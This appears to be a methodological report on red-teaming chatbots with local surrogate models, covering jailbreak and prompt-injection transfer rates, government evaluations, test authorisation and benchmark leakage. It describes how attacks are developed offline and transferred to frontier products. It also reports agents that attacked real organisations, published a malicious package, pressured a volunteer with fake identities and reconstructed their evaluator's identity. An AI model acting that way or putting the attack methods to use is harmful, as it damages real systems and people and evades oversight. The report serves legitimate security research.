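On a local copy, a team can keep the weights, software, hardware and random seed the same, so repeated runs usually give nearly the same answers. The team can then change one thing at a time. If a jailbreak works under the chatbot's system prompt and stops working when the team adds one sentence to that prompt, the sentence is probably the reason. On a live service, an unannounced update could explain the result equally well.

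A local copy also keeps test data private. A firm may not want to send another company its customers' records, or a set of dangerous questions that would lose its value if it leaked into training data. The copy gives the team white-box access too, including the ability to fine-tune and steer the model, which is rarely possible with a live chatbot.

The cost of running a local copy depends mainly on the model's size. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights at 16 bits each, which a good gaming graphics card can provide. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At 8 bits each, its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. Servers usually hold eight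 chips, so a tester would need to rent three servers, or 24 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that costs $96 an hour, or about $2,300 a day.

Hosted services spread the cost of chips over many customers. AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Renting two dozen chips for a few such runs makes no financial sense. Renting becomes worthwhile when a team has enough work to keep the chips in use, or needs access that no host will sell.

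A team can save money by running a smaller model from the same family or a heavily quantized version, but the copy will then resemble the live system less closely. A reasonable compromise is to develop the test on the cheaper version and repeat the important results on the exact weights the live system uses.

### How government institutes tested Chinese open models

The US and UK institutes have had to make these choices publicly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models tested in 2025. The most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on US frontier models.

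In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips with the developer's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, two months later, gives more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai, the developer, seems to serve that version. It again reproduced some of the developer's scores. CAISI didn't query Z.ai's service or any other host's, and it warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

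Reproducing a science score on the local copy is a good check on the model's ability but a weaker one on its refusals, because a missing system prompt might change what the model refuses without changing the score. A team that cares about refusals could also send a small set of borderline requests to both the copy and the developer's service. If the responses differ, the team would need to find out whether a filter is responsible.

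CAISI tested the safeguards of US models with their filters on and of open models with no filters added, since that is how people would use each. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in a set of openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. CAISI's explanation is that the safeguards fail when a request doesn't sound malicious. A firm whose chatbot can run code would learn little about this weakness from a local test made up only of questions.

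CAISI also treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a firm's chatbot, because its users can't change the weights.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks without using either developer's own service. Refusals hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

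Evaluators can't always wait for an open model's weights to be published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not state where the model was running. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. They still found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so other teams can now run the tests that the institutes left out.

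### Local does not mean contained

A model that only produces text can do little damage by itself, but an agent with tools can act on any system its machine can reach, even when the test runs on the team's own hardware.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran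 it.

Although these models were closed, the error was in the machines around them, so a team testing an open model could make the same error. Anthropic noted that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks. A downloaded model comes without such safeguards, so the team has to provide them.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It also revised its view of the models' part in the incidents, finding that they had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation therefore does not protect real systems, and may give the agent a reason to carry on.

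AISI had a similar incident without any faulty connection. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. General security monitoring detected the incident, as the test itself had no live monitoring.

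A team can block all outgoing connections by default, keep local copies of the software an agent needs, and open a connection only for a stated reason. Before the first run, it should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine, because in Anthropic's case both companies wrongly believed the machines were cut off from the internet. The prompt should list the systems in scope, and someone should be able to stop a run in progress. The machine shouldn't contain real passwords or customer data. It also shouldn't contain clues about the team, because AISI found in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and reconstructed some of its research activities.

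## Whether an attack found on one model works on another

A team that can't inspect a product's model directly may develop attacks on a surrogate model, then try them on the product. This helps only if the attacks transfer, meaning that they also succeed on the product's model. Attacks transfer well between copies with identical weights, but between different models, researchers have measured transfer rates from 0% to over 90%. The rate from one model to another can also be very different from the rate in the opposite direction.

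### Why the two directions differ

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the number of attacks that work on both models divided by the number that work on A. The rate from B to A is the number that work on both divided by the number that work on B.

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on both models. Ten work on A, 40 work on B, and eight work on both.

| Attacks that worked on | Also worked on A | Also worked on B |
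|---|---|---|
| A | | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| B | 8 of 40 (20%) | |

The first rate is four times the second because B fails four times as often as A.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found the same pattern in six real models. They built agents that used copies of Amazon, Gmail and four other websites, and combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 hidden injections to make 630 tests. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that would take it to the attacker's site. Injections succeeded in 80 tests on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, including about 71 that succeeded on both. The transfer rate was therefore 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26.0% in the other direction. The average transfer rate to the five other models was 82.5% from GPT-5 and 39.1% from DeepSeek-R1.

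For comparison, an injection picked at random from the 630 had a 43% chance of working on DeepSeek-R1 and a 13% chance of working on GPT-5. Among injections that had worked on one model, the chance of working on the other was roughly twice as high. This ratio is always the same in both directions when a tester runs the same attacks on both models, so the two transfer rates differ only because DeepSeek-R1 fails more often than GPT-5.

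Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Red teams usually have to move attacks from a weaker model to a stronger one, because their surrogate is easier to attack than the product. Even if few attacks transfer, testing only those that worked on the surrogate can greatly reduce the number of calls. A team that tried only the 273 injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would have found 71 of the 80 that work on GPT-5, with fewer than half the calls needed to try every injection.

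A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, the second-lowest rate, and those that did also worked on other models about 70% of the time on average. But the model completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks without an attack, so some injections may have failed because it had trouble using the websites.

The 630 injections were not developed on any one of these models, so the benchmark shows how much the models' weaknesses overlap. An attack automatically tuned to a single model may transfer less often.

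### The 2023 GCG results and attempts to repeat them

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, the gradient-guided token search. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and several small open models at once, then tried them on commercial systems. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. One possible reason for the high rate against OpenAI's models is that Vicuna, the main open model used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

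GCG's suffixes transfer less reliably than many people inferred from these results. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested them on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each set of surrogates and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the same requests without it. The suffixes had some effect on a few models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta, all of which developers had trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

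Some of this failure had little to do with transfer, because some of the suffixes barely worked on the model they were developed on. The three that Meade and colleagues developed on Llama-2-13B raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only four percentage points.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, since OpenAI might have patched its models against these suffixes or added filters that outsiders couldn't see. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

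*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes images developed on a 7-billion-parameter model to make other models comply with harmful requests. The paper also reports how often those models comply without the attack, a comparison worth copying because the attack's success rate alone can overstate transfer. GPT-5 complied with 26% of the requests with the attack and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% with the attack and 30% without it.

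### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition run by Gray Swan provides much more data on frontier models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an injection had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it to the user in its final answer.

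About 3% of the attempts succeeded (8,648). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each one once on the 13 models and two others. Four of these models couldn't process images, so they received only 2,449 of the attacks.

| Attacks that had worked on | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
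|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. This is the study's most discouraging result for a red team that wants to use an open model as a surrogate for a well-defended product.

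Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training must exploit a weakness that many models share, while simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model. That is plausible, but participants could also switch between models and adapt what had worked on one for use on another, which may have raised the transfer rates. Some of the 44 attacks may have been developed on easier models before they broke Opus. The data don't include where each attack was developed, so an attack developed only on Opus might transfer less often than 44% to 81% of the time.

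The attacks also resembled one another. A single template, with small changes of wording, produced 63 successful attacks across nine models and 21 scenarios. If the 276 Qwen3 VL attacks were independent, the fact that all of them failed on Opus would put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the transfer rate. Because so many of the attacks are related, the true bound is higher.

Some attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally broken. This is unsurprising, because an attack that works one time in five can enter the collection after a single success and then fail four reruns out of five. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again.

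These reruns provide a baseline for transfer rates. If a set of attacks succeeds in 60% of reruns on its source model and 45% of tries on a target, switching models has reduced the success rate by only a quarter. A tester who compared the 45% with an assumed 100% would attribute failures to the new model that also occur on the old one.

For the competition, Gray Swan asked providers to switch off any filters they applied by default. Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, and a filter might stop some of the attacks that transferred.

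### Predicting which attacks will transfer

In the competition, models' scores on a graduate-level science test had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. These results give a team little reason to expect that the most capable open model it can run will be the surrogate that most resembles a frontier product.

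Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it works strongly on the source model and when the source and target models represent text similarly. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They used each model as a source for the 19 others, which gave 380 pairs. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs.

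Each model answered every input ten times, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). A jailbreak's strength is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest. If nine answers scored 0 and one scored 1, the jailbreak would have a success of 1 but a strength of only 0.1, so a team that kept jailbreaks because they had worked once could keep weak ones.

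To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at a layer about four-fifths of the way through each model. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, which are its nearest neighbours. They did this separately for each model. The similarity score is

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

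If two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the score is 50 out of 150 distinct neighbours, or about 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare. The method compares only which prompts are close together, so it works even when the models have different numbers of activations.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well an input's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that didn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. Strength on the source was a good predictor for every pair of highly similar models, but sometimes a poor one for less similar pairs. When the researchers made a surrogate more similar to its target, jailbreaks transferred more often, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

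This measure shows whether the surrogate ranks attacks in the right order, not how often they transfer. If only 5% of attacks work on a target, but these are the strongest 5% on the surrogate, the ranking predicts success perfectly even though the transfer rate is low. A team in this position should first send the attacks that were strongest on the surrogate.

The similarity score also requires activations from both models, so a team with only black-box access to its target can't calculate it. The team can still measure strength, which requires only repeated answers from the surrogate.

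### Why attacks fail to carry over

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, propose an explanation based on how a model recognises harmful intent. They had a model predict the intent of a request, then removed parts of the request one at a time, treating a part as more important the more its removal changed the prediction.

In the main example, the two words that revealed a request was dangerous had 58% of the total importance for Llama-2-7B-Chat. When a GCG suffix developed on that model was added, the suffix had 63% of the importance and the two words had only 15%, and the jailbreak worked. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same suffix had 35% and the two words had 26%. The larger model could again detect that the request was harmful, and it refused.

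Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The search adjusts the suffix until it works on the source model, and nothing favours a suffix that would also work on other models. The resulting suffix depends on details of the source model's weights. It also depends on the exact order of its tokens. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the suffix, its share of the importance fell from 63% to 40% even on the source model.

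This explanation fits Meade and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred poorly between the two Llama 2 models, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. Removing words shows which parts of a request affect the model's prediction of its intent, but doesn't prove that a change in those parts' importance caused the refusal.

Searching on several models at once isn't enough by itself to make a suffix work on other models. It should help if overfitting is the main problem, since a suffix can't depend on the details of all the models it was searched on. Zou and colleagues searched this way in 2023, but Meade and colleagues used the same sets of models and still had no success on Llama 2, Gemma-7B or Starling-7B-beta.

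Attacks in ordinary language should depend less on one model's weights. Lin and colleagues developed attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat using GCG and PAIR, in which a language model writes and improves the attack. On the 13-billion-parameter version, GCG's attacks avoided a refusal on 1.4% of requests and PAIR's on 56.2%. However, the answers to PAIR's attacks averaged only 1.5 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Many lacked the usual refusal phrases but gave little harmful help.

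Transfer also varies with the request. GCG's suffixes avoided a refusal from GPT-4 on 27% of one set of requests and 87% of another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that success depends on the model, the request and the suffix. A transfer rate for a pair of models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested.

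### Attacks from open models that did reach frontier systems

Qwen3 VL's attacks failed on Opus 4.5, and Hofer and colleagues reported a failed transfer to GPT-5, but other results from 2026 show that open models can be useful surrogates.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They sent the 40 that had received the highest possible harm score, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted an attack as successful if the answer gave nearly complete harmful instructions.

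| Closed model | Attacks that worked, out of 40 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15% |

The choice of attacks probably affected the transfer rate more than the fact that GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer. All 40 attacks were very strong on their source model, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that strong attacks transfer best. The shared developer might have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was just as high for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

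These rates are uncertain because they come from only 40 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 70% would run from about 55% to 82%. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that the attacks were developed on, and no human checked its scores. Errors in its scoring could have affected both the choice of the 40 attacks and their measured success on the closed models. Under a stricter standard that required a detailed guide a novice could follow, the rate for GPT-5 fell to 17.5%.

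Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also tested transfer among open models. Attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20b 72% of the time, compared with 24% in the other direction. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Attacks from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 64% of the time, but on the smaller gpt-oss-20b only 16% of the time. The gpt-oss models were both harder to attack than Llama.

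Other studies found rates between these extremes. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 20.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% to GPT-4.1 and 36.2% to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared many kinds of attack and found that the best transferred about 43% of the time on average. Methods based on general persuasion or rewording strategies also transferred well, which fits the idea that attacks in ordinary language depend less on one model's details.

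Practitioners report such transfers too. CyberScoop interviewed Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, in September for *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026). According to the episode's description, he discusses jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The description gives no models, dates or success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper with Zou and may have meant those older attacks, so the interview adds little to the evidence about current models.

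These studies show that attacks developed on open models can work on some frontier models, especially if the attacks use ordinary language and already work very well on a surrogate that is itself hard to attack. The attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b met these conditions, while the GCG attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. Recent Claude models resisted most of the attacks developed on open models, but in web-agent tests by Korgul and colleagues, 52% of the injections that had worked on gpt-oss-120b also worked on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

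### What a failed transfer says about the target

If a transferred attack works on the live target, the team can report the failure as it would any other, regardless of which model the attack was found on. If the attack doesn't work, the team has learned only that it failed on this version of the target, with these settings and this number of tries.

A failed transfer is good evidence that a product lacks a weakness only when there was reason to expect the attack to expose that weakness if it existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the product has the weakness. If an attack from the surrogate would expose it only 20% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the estimate to 44%. If the attack would expose it 80% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to 17%.

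Testers learn less from additional attacks if they all rely on the same trick. Suppose testers start with a 50% estimate that the model has a weakness, and each attack has a 20% chance of exposing it if it exists. If ten independent attacks all failed, the estimate would fall to about 10%. If the ten were rewordings of one attack, it might stay close to 44%, the estimate after a single failure.

A model that resists transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks developed directly against it. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but participants who attacked Opus directly succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. A team that used only Qwen3 VL as a surrogate could have reported no successful attacks on Opus and missed its vulnerabilities in those 13 scenarios.

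If an attack found on the surrogate fails on the target, the team should rerun it several times on the surrogate to see how reliable it is there before drawing any conclusion. It should also send the attack to the target more than once and record whether a filter blocked it. If the attack works in nine of ten tries on the surrogate and never on the target, the team has good evidence that the two systems respond differently to that attack. To find out how easily attacks succeed on the target, the team still has to develop them using the target's own answers.

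## Preparing attacks offline before an authorised live test

A team can write, refine and discard attacks on a local model, then send only the finished ones to the live target. For the 300-case test that needed 60,000 calls, this might cut the live calls to 600 and the time they take from 20 hours to 12 minutes.

Another reason to prepare offline is "detection risk", which can mean that the product's defenders notice the test, that the provider suspends the tester's account, or that the provider learns the test cases. An authorised team should handle each of these differently.

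### What "detection risk" means

When defenders notice an authorised test, the team should record the detection as a result, because the operator needs to know whether its monitoring works. Useful details include which inputs set off an alert, how many calls the team had made by then, how long a person took to look at the alert, and what that person did. If ten inputs get forbidden answers and the monitoring flags six, the operator learns that ten attacks succeeded and that its monitoring missed four of them.

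A red team's requests can look just like a real attacker's, so the provider could suspend the team's account. Anthropic's safeguards team monitors use of its products, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user it suspects of a violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to get around its safeguards among the uses it prohibits.

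*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work. A suspension can also stop a researcher's unrelated projects if they depend on the same account. The evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common suspensions are, and it leaves out people who were too worried to start.

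The remedy is to get written permission before the test and to appeal if something goes wrong. Anthropic's policy forbids using another account to get around a ban.

If the provider finds out what the test cases are, it may block those inputs or train a later model on them. Blocking them protects customers, but the cases are then no longer a fair sample of what an attacker might try.

### What offline preparation leaves untested

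Some defences respond to a pattern of calls. For example, a provider might review an account that sends many versions of a refused request. A team that refines its attacks on the live product will test this defence, but a team that prepares its attacks offline may never trigger it. If the offline team reports that "monitoring raised no alerts", readers could conclude that the monitoring failed, even though it had little to detect.

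A live test of attacks prepared offline is realistic for an attacker who prepares the same way. It is less realistic for people who learn from the product's refusals, as US government investigators did when they got past four chatbots within 12 hours each. An operator worried about both kinds of attacker should agree to a separate session in which the testers start with unfinished attacks and refine them on the live product.

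The test report should state how much of the work was done offline. A line such as "58,000 calls to a local model, 600 calls to the product, no refinement on the product" is enough for a reader to see which defences the test could have triggered.

A similar gap can arise if the provider exempts the team's account from suspension. The team can then finish its work, but it can't see whether the provider would have stopped a real attacker. The provider can close this gap by leaving its detection on and logging what action it would have taken and when.

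### Who has to agree to the test

A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't authorise every test of the chatbot by itself, because the model provider's terms also apply.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They permit model evaluation and benchmarking within limits. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case, but each covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policies don't define "unsolicited", so the ban could apply to a test that a firm hired a red team to run but OpenAI didn't request. The firm should ask OpenAI first.

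The same policies bar customers from using OpenAI's models or output to train a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. A team that wants to train its surrogate on the product's answers, so that it matches the product more closely, should clear this with OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, also forbid extracting output automatically, so a team shouldn't run automated tests in the consumer app. Separate business terms govern the API.

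Anthropic forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization". Its policy allows security research on systems that the tester owns, or whose owner has agreed, but this exception appears under the rules on computer networks, not the rule on jailbreaking. The policy also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product. On a plain reading, a bank with an assistant built on Claude can let a red team probe the bank's own document store, but needs Anthropic's agreement before the team tries to jailbreak the assistant.

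Anthropic also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and members can apply for adjusted safeguards. A team that tests through one should record that it did so, since ordinary customers face different safeguards.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also give permission to test, but only for the flaws they list. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the companies' protections for researchers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Researcher access programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected.

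A team working on a local copy doesn't risk losing an account. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red teamers. But open-weight models have licences too, and the team should read the licence before it starts.

### The safe-harbour proposal and its successors

Longpre and colleagues argue that restrictive terms discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that malicious users exploit anyway. They ask AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, treats their work as authorised under US anti-hacking law, and waives any terms that would forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers an independent review of requests for access, and restores accounts that it suspended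 by mistake.

In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

Longpre and colleagues point out that the legal safe harbour lets a court judge a person's conduct afterwards, so a malicious user who claims to be a researcher loses the protection if they broke the rules. For the same reason, Longpre and colleagues oppose giving companies sole discretion over who acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

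The answer works less well for accounts, because a provider has to decide whether to block a request before it knows what the user will do with the response. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. If a company won't share that power, they suggest a transparent appeals process. Vetting deals with the problem more directly, but it could leave out independent researchers like the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

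OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but its usage policies still ban unsolicited testing. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard AI safe harbour for its customers. Those that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers who face claims from third parties.

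HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a firm adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's closed model, this doesn't commit the model's provider. A tester should therefore check that both companies have adopted it, or get separate permission from the provider. Testers should also check what a document means by the term, because Brundage and colleagues use "safe harbor" for reduced penalties for organisations that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

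A company's promise not to sue does not protect a tester from criminal charges. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department said four years earlier that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that existing protections generally cover security problems and may not cover other flaws in AI systems. A tester who finds that a chatbot leaks passwords is therefore more likely to be protected than one who finds that it gives biased advice.

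US copyright law also raises a question, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the US Copyright Office refused to add an exemption for AI research in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. If that is right, an exemption would have done little to stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

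The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets the timetable for the next round of exemptions, which would cover the three years starting in October 2027. The first comments on new exemptions are due on December 7, 2026 and the last on March 22, 2027.

### Test cases that leak

Typing a test case into a closed product sends it to the provider. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how often researchers had done this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's policy at the time let it train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through the API. Of 212 papers that had evaluated the models, 90 used the website, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks (standard test sets).

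These figures measure exposure and don't prove that OpenAI trained on the samples. They are also partly estimates, because Balloccu and colleagues counted a whole dataset when a paper didn't state how much of it the researchers had used. Most of the 90 papers came out before OpenAI released the API in March 2023, but some researchers were still using the website that September. Users could opt out of training, though Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any researchers had.

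A provider would find it hard to keep such data out of training. Testers add instructions around a question or change its wording, so a search for exact copies would miss many cases. The instructions may also make the data more useful for training, because they show the model how to approach the task.

For this reason, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) kept about 50 problems private and tested OpenAI's models on them mostly through the API. That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that even a private test set has to pass through the provider's servers if the model is closed. A provider can also promise not to train on data and still look at it. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training, but its terms still allow it to use their content to enforce its policies and keep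 its services safe. A jailbreak could therefore help OpenAI improve a filter without becoming training data.

Newer evidence shows how strongly leaked tests can distort a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four pretrained checkpoints by giving each a few solved problems and letting it continue writing. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, along with their reference solutions. Marking every reproduced problem as wrong cut its score from 100% to 3.7%. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

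HumanEval is public, so this leak didn't necessarily come from anyone's test queries. The paper also describes an audit of Kimi K3.1, an AI agent. In 23% of its attempts at a set of tasks, the agent stated grading rules it had never been given, which the previous version never did. The audit doesn't establish how the rules reached the model.

A leaked test can make a product look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse the exact prompts in the test while still answering new ones of the same kind. A red team can check for this by comparing its old attacks with new ones. Suppose 4 of 200 old attacks work on the product, compared with 20 of 200 new ones. The new attacks might be stronger, so the team should also run both sets on a local copy that hasn't changed. If both sets succeed equally often there, the provider has probably blocked the old attacks or trained the model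 on them.

Preparing attacks offline keeps the drafts from the target's provider only if all the tools also run locally. In a search such as TAP, the provider receives the drafts if it hosts the attacker or evaluator model. CSET advises teams to consider whether a testing tool sends sensitive data to an outside service.

### The stages of the test

Suppose a firm wants to test an internal chatbot that runs on a closed model. A sensible order of work is:

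1. Agree on a written scope. The firm and the model's provider specify the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of harm that the test covers, the maximum number of live calls, and who can stop it.
2. Choose a local model and record its exact version and settings.
3. Develop the attacks on one set of cases, where a case is a harmful request or an attacker's goal.
4. Apply the finished methods to a held-out set of cases that the team hasn't used before.
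5. Run the attacks on a staging copy, a private installation of the whole chatbot with no real customers or data.
6. Send a limited number of inputs to the live chatbot on the agreed dates.
7. Report the results, including those from the local model.

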